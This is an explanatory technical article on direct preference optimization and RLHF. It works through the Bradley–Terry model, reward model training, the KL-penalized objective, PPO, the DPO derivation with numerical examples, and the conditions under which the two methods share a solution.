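# Direct preference optimization and the missing reward model: what changes when the reward is written into the policy

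## How RLHF learns from human comparisons, and what it assumes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure that became widely known through ChatGPT. DPO removes the separate model that scores answers and the reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree on whether this changes anything besides the computation.

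RLHF suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily specify, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize articles and continue stories in a given style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then used it to train the much larger GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between fine-tuning on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

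### A language model as a policy

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y, written π(y|x). Anyone with the model can also compute π(y|x) for an answer that somebody else wrote.

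In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in a given situation. Each action usually changes the situation, as when a thermostat switches on a heater and the room warms up. Lambert notes that RLHF normally has no such sequence of actions and changing situations. The prompt is the situation, the complete answer is the single action, and the episode ends after one reward. Training adjusts the network's parameters to move probability from some answers to others.

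A model trained only on web text is a poor starting point for RLHF because it just continues whatever text it is given. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base completed a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continued into gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on example answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. RLHF then trains one copy of the fine-tuned model, called the policy, and measures how far it has moved from a frozen copy, called the reference model.

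### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

People then compare answers to the same prompt. A preference pair consists of two answers and a label marking which one a person preferred. Researchers came to favor comparisons over numerical scores for practical reasons. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when scoring answers numerically, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Labelers can also rank more than two answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

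A collection of pairs is not yet something to maximize. RLHF gets from one to the other through the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

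The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. A score difference of 2 gives 0.88, so a person would still pick the lower-scoring answer about one time in eight.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, a fact that the derivation of DPO uses. The model also requires comparisons to be consistent with one another. If A scores 2 above B, and B scores 2 above C, then A scores 4 above C and people should prefer A to C 98% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model also represents disagreement and indifference the same way. If half the labelers firmly want a short answer and the other half firmly want a long one,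 the best fit is a score difference of zero, as it would be if nobody cared.

It is hard to tell from agreement rates how far real judgments depart from these assumptions. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same score difference and labelers chose independently, that rate would correspond to a difference of about 1.6, so the figure is compatible with one shared score plus noise, but it is equally compatible with lasting differences of taste. A better test is whether scores learned from some people predict the choices of others. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers whose choices had supplied the training data. The loss is small, but these were contractors whom the researchers had selected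 with one screening test and given detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. This evidence seems to support Lambert's view that the Bradley–Terry formula is a useful approximation that often works well, but not much more than that.

### Training the reward model

The hidden scores have to come from somewhere. In RLHF they come from an explicit reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model, so that it starts with some grasp of text, and replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a score. They then adjust its parameters φ to minimize the following loss over the preference pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one:

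$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the person made, so minimizing the loss finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A pair contributes a loss of 0.13 if the network scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower. Training is thus ordinary classification on a fixed set of labeled examples.

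The reward model overfits easily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together, it overfit in a single pass over the data because the same answer appeared in several comparisons. They fixed this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt in the same training step.

Training a separate reward model lets developers score answers that no person has compared. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model for every score. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe other uses for reward models, such as selecting fine-tuning data and ranking candidate answers before a user sees one. They classify DPO separately, under implicit rewards, because it defines its reward through the language model's own probabilities.

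### High reward at a limited distance

With a score in hand, the obvious plan is to change the policy until its answers score as high as possible. RLHF subtracts a penalty first. The objective, in the form that Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

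The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the policy and the reference model π_ref agree exactly. The number beta (β) sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref.

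An example with two possible answers shows the tradeoff between reward and the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the rewards are 1 and 0. A policy that gives the better answer a probability of 0.9 raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.37. With a beta of 0.05, the penalty is 0.02, so the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.88. With a beta of 2, the penalty is 0.74, so the objective falls to 0.16.

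*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a beta of 0.05 in its PPO experiments and lowered it to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, which are harder to exploit. Beta sets how strongly divergence from the reference model is penalized, but it does not guarantee a particular divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted beta during training to reach a target divergence.

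The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model was trained on answers from models close to the reference model, and nobody has checked its scores on very different text. A policy that drifts toward such text may get high scores for bad answers, a failure called over-optimization. Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty was part of the task in their style experiments, because they asked people to judge style alone and relied on the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty also preserves variety. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes it as a bonus for entropy, meaning spread among the possible answers, which discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single one.

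### What PPO does, and why it needs fresh answers

Standard supervised learning is enough to fit the reward model. Maximizing the objective is harder because it involves an average over answers that the policy itself generates. The policy generates each answer by sampling discrete tokens, and a tiny change in its parameters either leaves a sampled token unchanged or replaces it with a different one. As a result, gradients can't be backpropagated from the reward through the sampled tokens to the parameters.

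Policy-gradient methods get around this by working with probabilities. They take a sampled answer, ask how much better or worse it scored than expected (its advantage, A), and push its probability up or down accordingly. The direction of the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the parameters that makes answer y more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the policy-gradient algorithm that OpenAI's early RLHF work used. One round of it runs as follows:

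1. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The reference model computes the probability of the same answers, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from the score.
4. A further network, the value function, estimates what reward to expect, and the difference between the actual and the expected reward gives the advantage.
5. The algorithm updates the policy, and the next round begins with new answers.

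The answers must be new because the average in the formula is over y ∼ π, meaning the answers the policy produces now, and each update changes those. Suppose a policy wrote half its answers as lists at the start of training and now hardly ever does. With a batch from the start, half of the updates would be based on lists. The batch would also contain no examples of whatever habit has replaced them, so the reward model would never score that habit.

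PPO allows some reuse of each batch, and according to Lambert, practitioners commonly take one to four update steps before sampling again. Because the policy changes after it generates the batch, PPO weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was generated. PPO also clips this ratio, which removes the incentive to move it outside a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, a good token that is already more than 1.2 times as probable as it was gets no further increase from that batch. Clipping limits how quickly the policy moves away from its recent version, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves in total from the frozen reference model.

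This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that it uses answers sampled from the current policy. Offline training, including DPO in its original form, uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. On-policy training takes a lot of memory and compute because PPO can require four large networks at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function) and must generate text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF complex and often unstable, which is why they looked for an alternative.

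The reward model can also benefit from new comparisons collected during training. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on comparisons of the original model's answers with one that they kept retraining on new comparisons as the policy improved. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with continued collection 71% of the time. Continued collection made no visible difference on the style tasks, perhaps because those tasks needed very little data.

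### Four commitments

From here on, a commitment is something a method must assume or do for its justification to hold. RLHF as described has four commitments. This list is the reference's own and does not appear in the papers.

1. **One hidden score explains the comparisons.** Where choices run in circles or people divide into camps, the fitted score is a compromise that may describe nobody's preferences.
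2. **The goal is high reward at a limited distance from a reference model.** The comparisons do not dictate this goal. Developers choose it, along with the reference model and beta.
3. **A separate model learns the score and can be applied to new answers.** The policy improves only insofar as those scores hold up on answers that no person has compared.
4. **The policy learns from its own answers.** This does not follow from having a reward model, which could just as well rank a fixed collection of text, and it does not strictly require one, since people could judge each new batch by hand at far greater cost.

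## How DPO writes the reward in terms of the policy

PPO looks for a policy that scores well on the RLHF objective by sampling answers and adjusting their probabilities. The objective also has an exact solution, a short formula that gives the best policy for any reward, reference model and beta. Nobody can evaluate this formula for a real language model, because it contains a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward for which a given policy would be best, then put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The sum then cancels, and the loss that RLHF uses to train a reward model becomes a loss that trains the policy.

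Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the worst answer is the most likely. Beta is 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B also 73%, and C to A 88%.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average, over the policy's answers, of the reward minus β log(π/π_ref). Flipping the sign and dividing by beta turns the maximization into a minimization. Writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) then gathers everything into one ratio:

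$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] \;=\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The right-hand side resembles a KL divergence between the policy and whatever stands in the denominator. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, points out the catch: the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to 1 over the possible answers. Their sum is the partition function,

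$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π*. The quantity to minimize then equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no effect on log Z(x), so only the divergence matters. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself:

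$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then divides the products by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1. In the example, Z = 2.793.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Product | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
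| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The log-ratio in the last column is log(π*/π_ref), which the next step uses.

The optimal policy gives C more than half of the probability but keeps some for A and B. Its average reward is 1.350 and its divergence from the reference model is 0.323, so its objective value is 1.027. The untrained reference model has a value of 0.7. A policy that always answered C would receive the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.609, for a value of 0.391, which is lower than the reference model's.

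Beta controls how much the rewards change the reference probabilities. With a beta of 0.5, the optimal probabilities are 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. With a beta of 5, they are 0.429, 0.315 and 0.256, and A is still the most probable answer.

The formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work in reinforcement learning. A year before DPO appeared, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted it statistically in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference model as a prior, the distribution before any evidence, and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The optimal policy is then the posterior, the prior updated on that evidence, and Z is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1. Without the KL penalty, they note, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human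 preferences perfectly.

Korbak and colleagues also separate two tasks that discussions of reinforcement learning tend to conflate. The first is defining the target distribution by choosing a reward, a reference model and a beta. The second is training a network to approximate that distribution. PPO is a method for the second task, and because the target does not depend on it, other methods could be used instead.

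### Reading the reward off the policy

The simplest such method would be to compute π* directly and sample from it, but this is infeasible because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, according to Rafailov and colleagues.

They therefore solved the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

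$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This rewriting is called the reparameterization of the reward. The log-ratio term is the implicit reward, which anyone with the policy and the reference model can compute for any answer. The other term still contains the intractable sum, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

In the example, the log-ratios are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, and log Z is 1.027. Adding log Z to each log-ratio recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z. B's reward of 1 is just below 1.027, so its implicit reward is slightly negative and its probability drops from 0.3 to 0.292, although B is better than the answer that the reference model favored. The sign of an implicit reward therefore does not indicate whether an answer is good.

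The quantity β log Z equals the highest value the objective can reach for the prompt, which is why 1.027 was also the value of the optimal policy above. Rafailov and colleagues interpret it as a value function of the reference model, similar to the baseline that PPO's extra network estimates. Leaving it out of the reward would not change the optimal policy but could make the policy gradient very noisy. Learning it with a network is also difficult. DPO needs no such network because the term disappears in the next step.

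### Putting the policy into the Bradley–Terry model

Two answers to the same prompt have the same β log Z(x) in their rewards, so it drops out of the difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses. With ρ(y) for the ratio of the optimal policy's probability of an answer to the reference model's, the result is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_1) - \log \rho(y_2)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

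For C and A, the difference between the log-ratios is 0.973 − (−1.027) = 2, the same as the difference between the rewards, so the formula again gives 88%. It still gives 73% for the other two pairs, so the log-ratios of the two policies predict human choices exactly as well as the hidden rewards did.

Z(x) also cancels when people rank more than two answers. Rafailov and colleagues show this by repeating the derivation for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which a person picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Z(x) cancels at every pick because all the answers share one prompt. DPO could therefore in principle learn from rankings of four to nine answers, like those Ouyang and colleagues collected. Lambert says practitioners use the ranking form far less than the pairwise one.

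### The DPO loss

The formula above describes the optimal policy, which nobody has yet. DPO puts the policy being trained, π_θ, in its place and adjusts the parameters θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

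This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the network r_φ. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book, Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model. He says people often misunderstand this because the procedure appears to train only a policy. DPO learns both at once, because each setting of the parameters defines a policy and the implicit reward for which that policy is optimal.

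The loss for each preference pair depends on four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two answers under the policy and under the reference model. Each is a sum of token log-probabilities. The answers come from the dataset, so training requires no sampling, and the gradient passes directly from the loss to the parameters. This avoids the non-differentiable sampling step that led RLHF to use policy-gradient methods. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once before training. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use compared with running both models side by side.

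At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69, whatever its label. At the optimal policy in the example, the loss is 0.13 when someone preferred C to A and 2.13 when someone preferred A to C. Since 88% of people prefer C, the average loss over these comparisons is 0.37. No policy can lower this average, because predicting any probability other than 88% would fit the actual mix of choices less well.

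The loss has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, entering through the reference model in the log-ratios. Beta multiplies these log-ratios inside the sigmoid, converting changes in probability into units of reward. Suppose the comparisons imply that one answer's reward is 2 higher than another's. With a beta of 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities must grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, relative to the reference model. With their default of 0.1, it must grow by e^20, or about 485 million. A smaller beta therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model for the same preferences, as in the RLHF objective.

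In the full procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers sample pairs of answers from the reference model, have people label them, and then minimize the loss. In practice, Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public datasets, whose answers often come from another model. If that model is available, they use it as the reference model. Otherwise, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use the result as the reference model, so that it is closer to the data. They did this in their dialogue experiments, where a large unknown model had written the answers and they trained the much smaller Pythia-2.8B.

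DPO took some months to catch on after its release in May 2023. Lambert attributes the delay to the search for suitable data and settings, particularly surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released that October, was the first of many well-known models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Llama 3 Instruct was a later example.

### What each training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how a preference pair changes the policy. Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward of the current policy and u for the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the frozen reference model contributes nothing to the derivative of u. The result is

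$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the last bracket makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the opposite choice from the one the person made. If the implicit reward already ranks the pair correctly by 2 points, the weight is 0.12. If it ranks the two answers equally, the weight is 0.5, and if it ranks them wrongly by 2 points, the weight is 0.88. Pairs that the policy gets wrong therefore change it most. (One line in the paper's appendix swaps the two rewards, which would reverse this; the main text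 has the correct form.)

The weight also determines where training stops. Suppose 100 people compare A and C, and 88 of them prefer C. At the start, every comparison has a weight of 0.5, so the 88 votes for C outweigh the 12 for A and the gap between the implicit rewards grows. Once the gap reaches 2, each vote for C has a weight of 0.12 and each vote for A has a weight of 0.88. Both sides then have a total weight of about 10.6 (88 × 0.12 and 12 × 0.88), so the gap stops growing. RLHF's reward model would have learned the same gap.

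Rafailov and colleagues tested a version without the weight, which simply raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. They found that it can make the language model degenerate, probably because nothing slows the updates once a pair is ranked correctly, and the log-probability of a rejected answer can keep falling without limit.

PPO also multiplies ∇ log π by a number, the advantage of a newly sampled answer. DPO's number depends on how badly the policy ranks two answers already in the dataset.

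The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert lists this as a risk of DPO. But a drop in a preferred answer's probability is not necessarily an error. In the example, people prefer B to A, yet the exact solution gives B slightly less probability than the reference model did because C gains so much.

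### Whether the log-ratio form excludes any rewards

An explicit reward model can output any number for any answer, but an implicit reward must be beta times the log-ratio of two probability distributions, which looks like a severe restriction. The original rewards in the example, 0, 1 and 2, do not meet it. If they were log-ratios with a beta of 1, the policy's probabilities would be 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to 2.793 instead of 1.

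Rafailov and colleagues show that the restriction costs nothing, because comparisons leave the absolute level of the rewards undetermined anyway. They call two rewards r and r′ equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

Rewards that are equivalent to one another form an equivalence class. For example, (0, 1, 2), (10, 11, 12) and (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973) are in the same class, but (0, 2, 4) is in a different one because the gaps between the answers' rewards are larger.

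Two lemmas show why it does not matter which member of a class a method finds. By Lemma 1, equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities because f(x) cancels in every difference, so comparisons cannot determine f(x). By Lemma 2, equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective. Adding 10 to every reward in the example multiplies all three products and Z by e^10, so the probabilities stay at 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

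By Theorem 1, every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some distribution π, provided that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero and β is positive. The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts β log Z(x). This changes the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class. By the reparameterization, the result equals β log(π/π_ref), where π is the optimal policy for the original reward.

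A further proposition in the paper's appendix shows that each class has only one such member. Suppose two policies π and π′ had log-ratio rewards in the same class that differed by f(x). Then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every answer. Both distributions sum to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. For a fixed reference model and β, every class therefore corresponds to exactly one policy. DPO uses the member of the class for which Z(x) is 1. In the example, this member is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973). Multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponentials of these values gives the optimal probabilities without rescaling.

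The reference probabilities must be positive, which is easy to satisfy in theory because the usual final layer of a language model gives every token a positive probability. If the reference model gave C zero probability, any policy that could produce C would have an infinite KL penalty, and no finite reward could make C worth producing.

Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable distribution exists, but not that a particular network can represent it or that training on a particular dataset will find it.

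### When RLHF and DPO have the same solution

With the derivation in place, it is possible to list what must hold for RLHF and DPO, given the same comparisons, to arrive at the same policy π*:

1. **The comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model.** Some hidden reward must explain the probability of every choice.
2. **The policy class contains every distribution.** The policy class is the set of distributions that the network can represent. RLHF's reward model must likewise be able to express the hidden reward.
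3. **There is enough data on all the relevant answers.** The recorded choices must reveal the true preference probabilities, including those for answers that the policy might come to produce.
4. **Optimization is exact.** Each method must reach the best solution of its own training problem.

Under these conditions, RLHF and DPO both arrive at the same policy, π*. Both methods minimize the same kind of classification loss, which is lowest when the predicted preference probabilities equal the true ones. RLHF's reward model therefore learns the hidden reward up to a constant for each prompt. By Lemma 2, these constants do not affect the optimal policy, so exact reinforcement learning finds π*. DPO's implicit reward also matches the hidden reward up to a constant for each prompt, and by Theorem 1 and the uniqueness result, only π* has such an implicit reward.

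*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) states a similar result, assuming that the dataset contains the true preference probabilities, that these follow Bradley–Terry, and that a sufficiently expressive model is optimized perfectly. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that the policy class does not need to contain every distribution, as long as it contains the optimal policy and the reward model can express the true reward. They still assume infinite data and exact optimization, and they note that the two methods can approach the shared solution along different paths and at different speeds.

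DPO inherits the first condition from RLHF. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, identifies two approximations in RLHF. The first is that scores for individual answers can replace preferences between pairs, and the second is that a reward model trained on collected answers will generalize to those the policy samples. The paper describes DPO as an attempt to avoid the second approximation. DPO still uses a score for each answer, now in the form of a log-ratio.

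Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, show that DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model can agree under weaker conditions than they need to reach the true optimum. They assume exact optimization, a reward model and a policy that can express the same set of rewards, and a policy class that contains DPO's best solution. The two methods then have the same solutions for any number of comparisons and any coverage of the possible answers. This is because maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, and describing the same set of models with different parameters does not change which model fits best. Sparse or misleading comparisons can therefore lead both methods to the same wrong policy. When comparisons are missing altogether, several policies may fit equally well, and two training runs may end at different ones.

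Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) that the list is incomplete. They claim that DPO's derivation is valid only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred answer in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favors the rejected answer, because the KL penalty may keep the policy from making the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.

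The example with a beta of 5 is a case of this kind. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.429 and C only 0.256, although people prefer C 88% of the time. The derivation still holds, though. The implicit rewards are −0.763, 0.237 and 1.237, which differ from 0, 1 and 2 by a constant, so all the preference probabilities are intact and exact DPO would arrive at this same policy. The relation that Yang and colleagues themselves derive from the closed-form optimum leads to the same conclusion:

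$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The equation holds whether its left-hand side is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that RLHF produces a policy that favors the rejected answer in such cases, and that this policy is the optimal tradeoff between reward and divergence under RLHF. So their condition seems unnecessary for the equivalence.

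It does show when the shared solution will favor the answers that people prefer. Both methods correctly order answers by log-ratio, which measures how much more probable each answer has become relative to the reference model. The order by probability also depends on how probable the reference model made each answer. For A and C, the two orders agree only if beta is below about 2.18. Yang and colleagues add that DPO's updates weaken as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so training may stall while the policy still favors the rejected answer. That would violate the fourth condition on the list, exact optimization.

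## The view that only the computation changed

Because RLHF and DPO have the same solution under ideal conditions, DPO can naturally be read as a way to carry out RLHF with less computation. Rafailov and colleagues present it this way, writing that a simple classification loss can optimize the RLHF objective "exactly" and that DPO trains a language model "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". Lambert agrees, and his lecture calls the optimal policy and the reward model "two views of the same object" because each can be derived from the other. He treats DPO as one of several interchangeable optimizers in a longer cycle of feedback and training.

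### The case for calling DPO a form of RLHF

The view rests on Korbak and colleagues' distinction between choosing a target distribution and training a network to approximate it. PPO is one way to do the training, and researchers have also used REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm. Replacing REINFORCE with PPO doesn't change the target, and on this view neither does replacing PPO with DPO.

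On this view, RLHF should produce π*, whether or not PPO reaches it. A PPO run that ends at a different policy has fallen short of RLHF's own objective. A method that gets closer to π* from the same comparisons is a better way of doing RLHF, even if it barely resembles reinforcement learning.

DPO keeps the first two of RLHF's four commitments. It still assumes that one hidden score explains the comparisons, and it still seeks high reward at a limited distance from a reference model. In the earlier example, labelers are evenly split between short and long answers. RLHF's reward model gives both kinds the same score, so if the reference model writes short answers 70% of the time, the optimal policy does too. DPO's loss is lowest when the two log-ratios are equal, which also gives 70%. Both methods therefore resolve the disagreement between the two groups of labelers by keeping the reference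 model's proportions. Cycles have the same effect. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, two thirds prefer C to A, and every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal and both methods return the reference model unchanged.

Objections to reducing human values to one score therefore apply to both methods. Dropping the reward model does not answer a critic who thinks that a single score erases minority views. This is probably the most secure consequence of the view, because it depends only on the preference model that the two methods share, not on how well anyone optimizes either one.

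On this view, the other two commitments, a separate reward model and training on the policy's own answers, are details of PPO. The log-ratios already contain the reward, so a separate reward model would duplicate them. PPO samples new answers to improve its policy against a fixed reward, a problem DPO solves with algebra.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They knew the true reward only in the first task, where a separate sentiment classifier supplied it. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews from IMDb, then trained it to continue a review in a positive tone from its first two to eight tokens. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and formed all six possible pairs. In each pair, they marked the continuation that the classifier rated more positive as preferred.

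They then made 22 training runs across the methods, varying how far the policy could move from the reference model. For DPO they used betas from 0.05 to 5, and for PPO they set target divergences from 3 to 12. Every 100 steps they measured the average true reward and the KL divergence. Plotting reward against divergence shows each method's frontier, the highest reward it reached at each divergence.

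DPO's frontier was above PPO's at every divergence. It was also above the frontier of a PPO version trained directly on the classifier's scores. The second comparison is more informative because that version had no errors from a learned reward. Given the true reward, the exact solution of the RLHF objective earns the most reward possible at its divergence, so any policy above that version's frontier shows that PPO had not reached the optimum. This fits well with the view that only the computation changed and that DPO was the better optimizer.

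The experiment is weaker evidence that the two methods share a solution, because the first condition for that solution did not hold. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people sometimes pick the continuation with the lower score, but the labels in the experiment always favored the one with the higher score.

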